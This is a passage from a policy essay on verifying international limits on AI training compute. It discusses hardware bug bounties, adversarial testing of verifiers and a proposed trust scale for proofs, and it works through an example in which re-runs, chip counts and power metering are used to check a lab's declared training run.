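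Bounties for hardware flaws are also small relative to the stakes. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that Nvidia had no bug bounty programme and that companies with one rarely offered more than $100,000 for even the worst flaws. That is less than half of Base's top reward. Repairs can cost far more than a rollup's, because a software update can't always fix a flaw in a chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

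Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an attempt to let outsiders attack a working system. Lucid, which has a commercial interest, is installing equipment on two servers with eight H100s each to check where the chips are, how their operator uses them and which model they have loaded. A government-funded institute will attack the system using a plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance, and will publish the results even if the system fails. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that the system is not ready for a treaty. It also cites Amodo's progress tracker, which reports that nobody has started attacking systems that re-run AI work.

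A team could also test its AI verifier by planting false claims. By the same arithmetic as for re-runs, if the verifier caught all 300 of 300 independent attempts, the team could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks of that kind. The test covers only attacks the team thought of.

For closed models, the nearest equivalent of a bug bounty hunter may be an employee, who can see things that outsiders can't. RAND's scheme includes rewards for whistleblowers. The papers that introduced GPT-4 and Google's Gemini listed 287 and 1,254 contributors, so there are many potential witnesses. But a government could give the illegal work to a few people it trusts, and automated research may reduce the number of people a project needs.

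### From advisory proofs to deciding proofs

L2BEAT's stages grade how much power people keep over a rollup. An AI scale would also have to grade how thoroughly somebody has looked for deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels for this. The lowest is an audit of one system over a few weeks, mostly through the interface customers use. The highest is continuous verification that is designed to detect active deception and gives "treaty-grade" confirmation.

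A scale for the first purpose could have three levels:

| Level | What the proof does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Informs people, who decide | Outsiders can rebuild the verifier, and its developers publish what it leaves out |
| Default | A claim stands if two checks with different weaknesses support it, unless people overrule them | Outsiders have attacked the whole system and published the results; at least 300 planted false claims all failed; samples remain available for later checks |
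| Deciding | People step in only if checks contradict each other | Several years of rewarded attacks without a successful forgery; a tested way to replace flawed hardware; a check for unlogged work, if the claim depends on there being none |

The level should apply to a claim and a version of the software, not to a company. A new verifier would need new evidence, because upgrades can introduce flaws. Losing a safeguard should lower the level, as it does on L2BEAT's scale.

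The claim that an output came from a particular open model could reach the default level first, because anyone can re-run the model. A limit on training should stay advisory for now, because proofs of training and methods for finding hidden chips are both too weak. A claim about an evaluation score falls between the two.

The flexHEG proposals include another form of staged trust. After a serious incident, governments could begin by allowing only workloads they know to be safe, and add others as evidence accumulates. This would prevent more mistakes than starting with few limits, but it would block much harmless work at first.

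### One training claim, three checks

Suppose two rival states agree that no training run may use more than 10^25 operations. A lab in one of them declares a run of 8 × 10^24 operations. The lab also performs 1.2 × 10^25 operations of other work at the same site, mostly answering customers' queries, for a total of 2 × 10^25.

1. Before the run, the lab registers its chips and generates the starting weights from a public seed. Inspectors from the other state install a sealed power meter.
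2. During the run, the lab publishes fingerprints of its checkpoints and of its log of other work. The chips sign counts of their operations.
3. Afterwards, the verifier randomly picks 30 segments of the training run and a sample of the other work, and re-runs them in a trusted cluster. It also adds up the chips' counts.
4. The verifier compares the declared total with the power reading. If tests have shown that this hardware performs about 4 × 10^11 operations per joule, the declared work should take about 14 GWh.

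If the meter shows 15 GWh, the declaration is consistent with the reading, allowing for an error of 10%. If it shows 25 GWh, the site could have performed 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 1.6 × 10^25 more than the log explains. That difference is larger than the limit for a whole run.

| Re-run | Chip counts | Power meter | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The declaration is right for this site | Accept it and keep a sample |
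| Flag | Pass | Pass | Rounding differences, or a log of a different run of the same size | Ask for an explanation and re-run new segments |
| Pass | Flag | Pass | A faulty counter or an error in the chip register | Inspect the chips concerned |
| Pass | Pass | Flag | A faulty meter, unusual cooling or unregistered chips | Inspect the building |
| Flag | Flag | Pass | The log does not describe what the chips did | Re-run much more and delay the model's release |
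| Flag | Pass | Flag | A false log and possibly unregistered chips | Inspect the building and delay the release |
| Pass | Flag | Flag | A second run on registered chips, missing from the log | Demand the missing records and pause the site |
| Flag | Flag | Flag | A false declaration or sabotaged instruments | Pause the site and call the two governments together |

The fourth row shows why a majority of the checks shouldn't be enough to accept a claim. Two of the three checks support the lab, so a two-of-three rule like the one Buterin proposed for rollups would accept its claim. But the re-run covers only logged work and the counts cover only registered chips, so neither could have detected extra chips in the next room. Only the meter covers those chips, and its warning should be enough to send in inspectors.

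The lab might blame its cooling system, which would have to use about 80% as much power as the declared computing. Inspectors can test this within days by metering the cooling system separately. The lab's government might refuse them entry, but the agreement could treat a refusal as a violation, as nuclear agreements tend to.

States can be reluctant to demand an inspection if doing so amounts to an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to request one at short notice, but Baker and colleagues report that none has ever taken place. Routine visits have a better record. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. If inspectors already visited the lab's sites on random dates, they could check the next room without anyone having to voice a suspicion.

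The power check becomes much weaker at a larger site. If the declared work totalled 2 × 10^26 operations, a 10% error could hide two runs at the limit. Meters on each rack could reduce the error, but the verifier would have to install and protect many more devices.

If inspectors find unregistered chips, they can seal them and question the staff. The agreement can require the lab to delay its next run and keep the illegal model out of public use, and the other state can impose penalties. But the lab may already have copied the model's weights to another site, where the meter can't detect their use.
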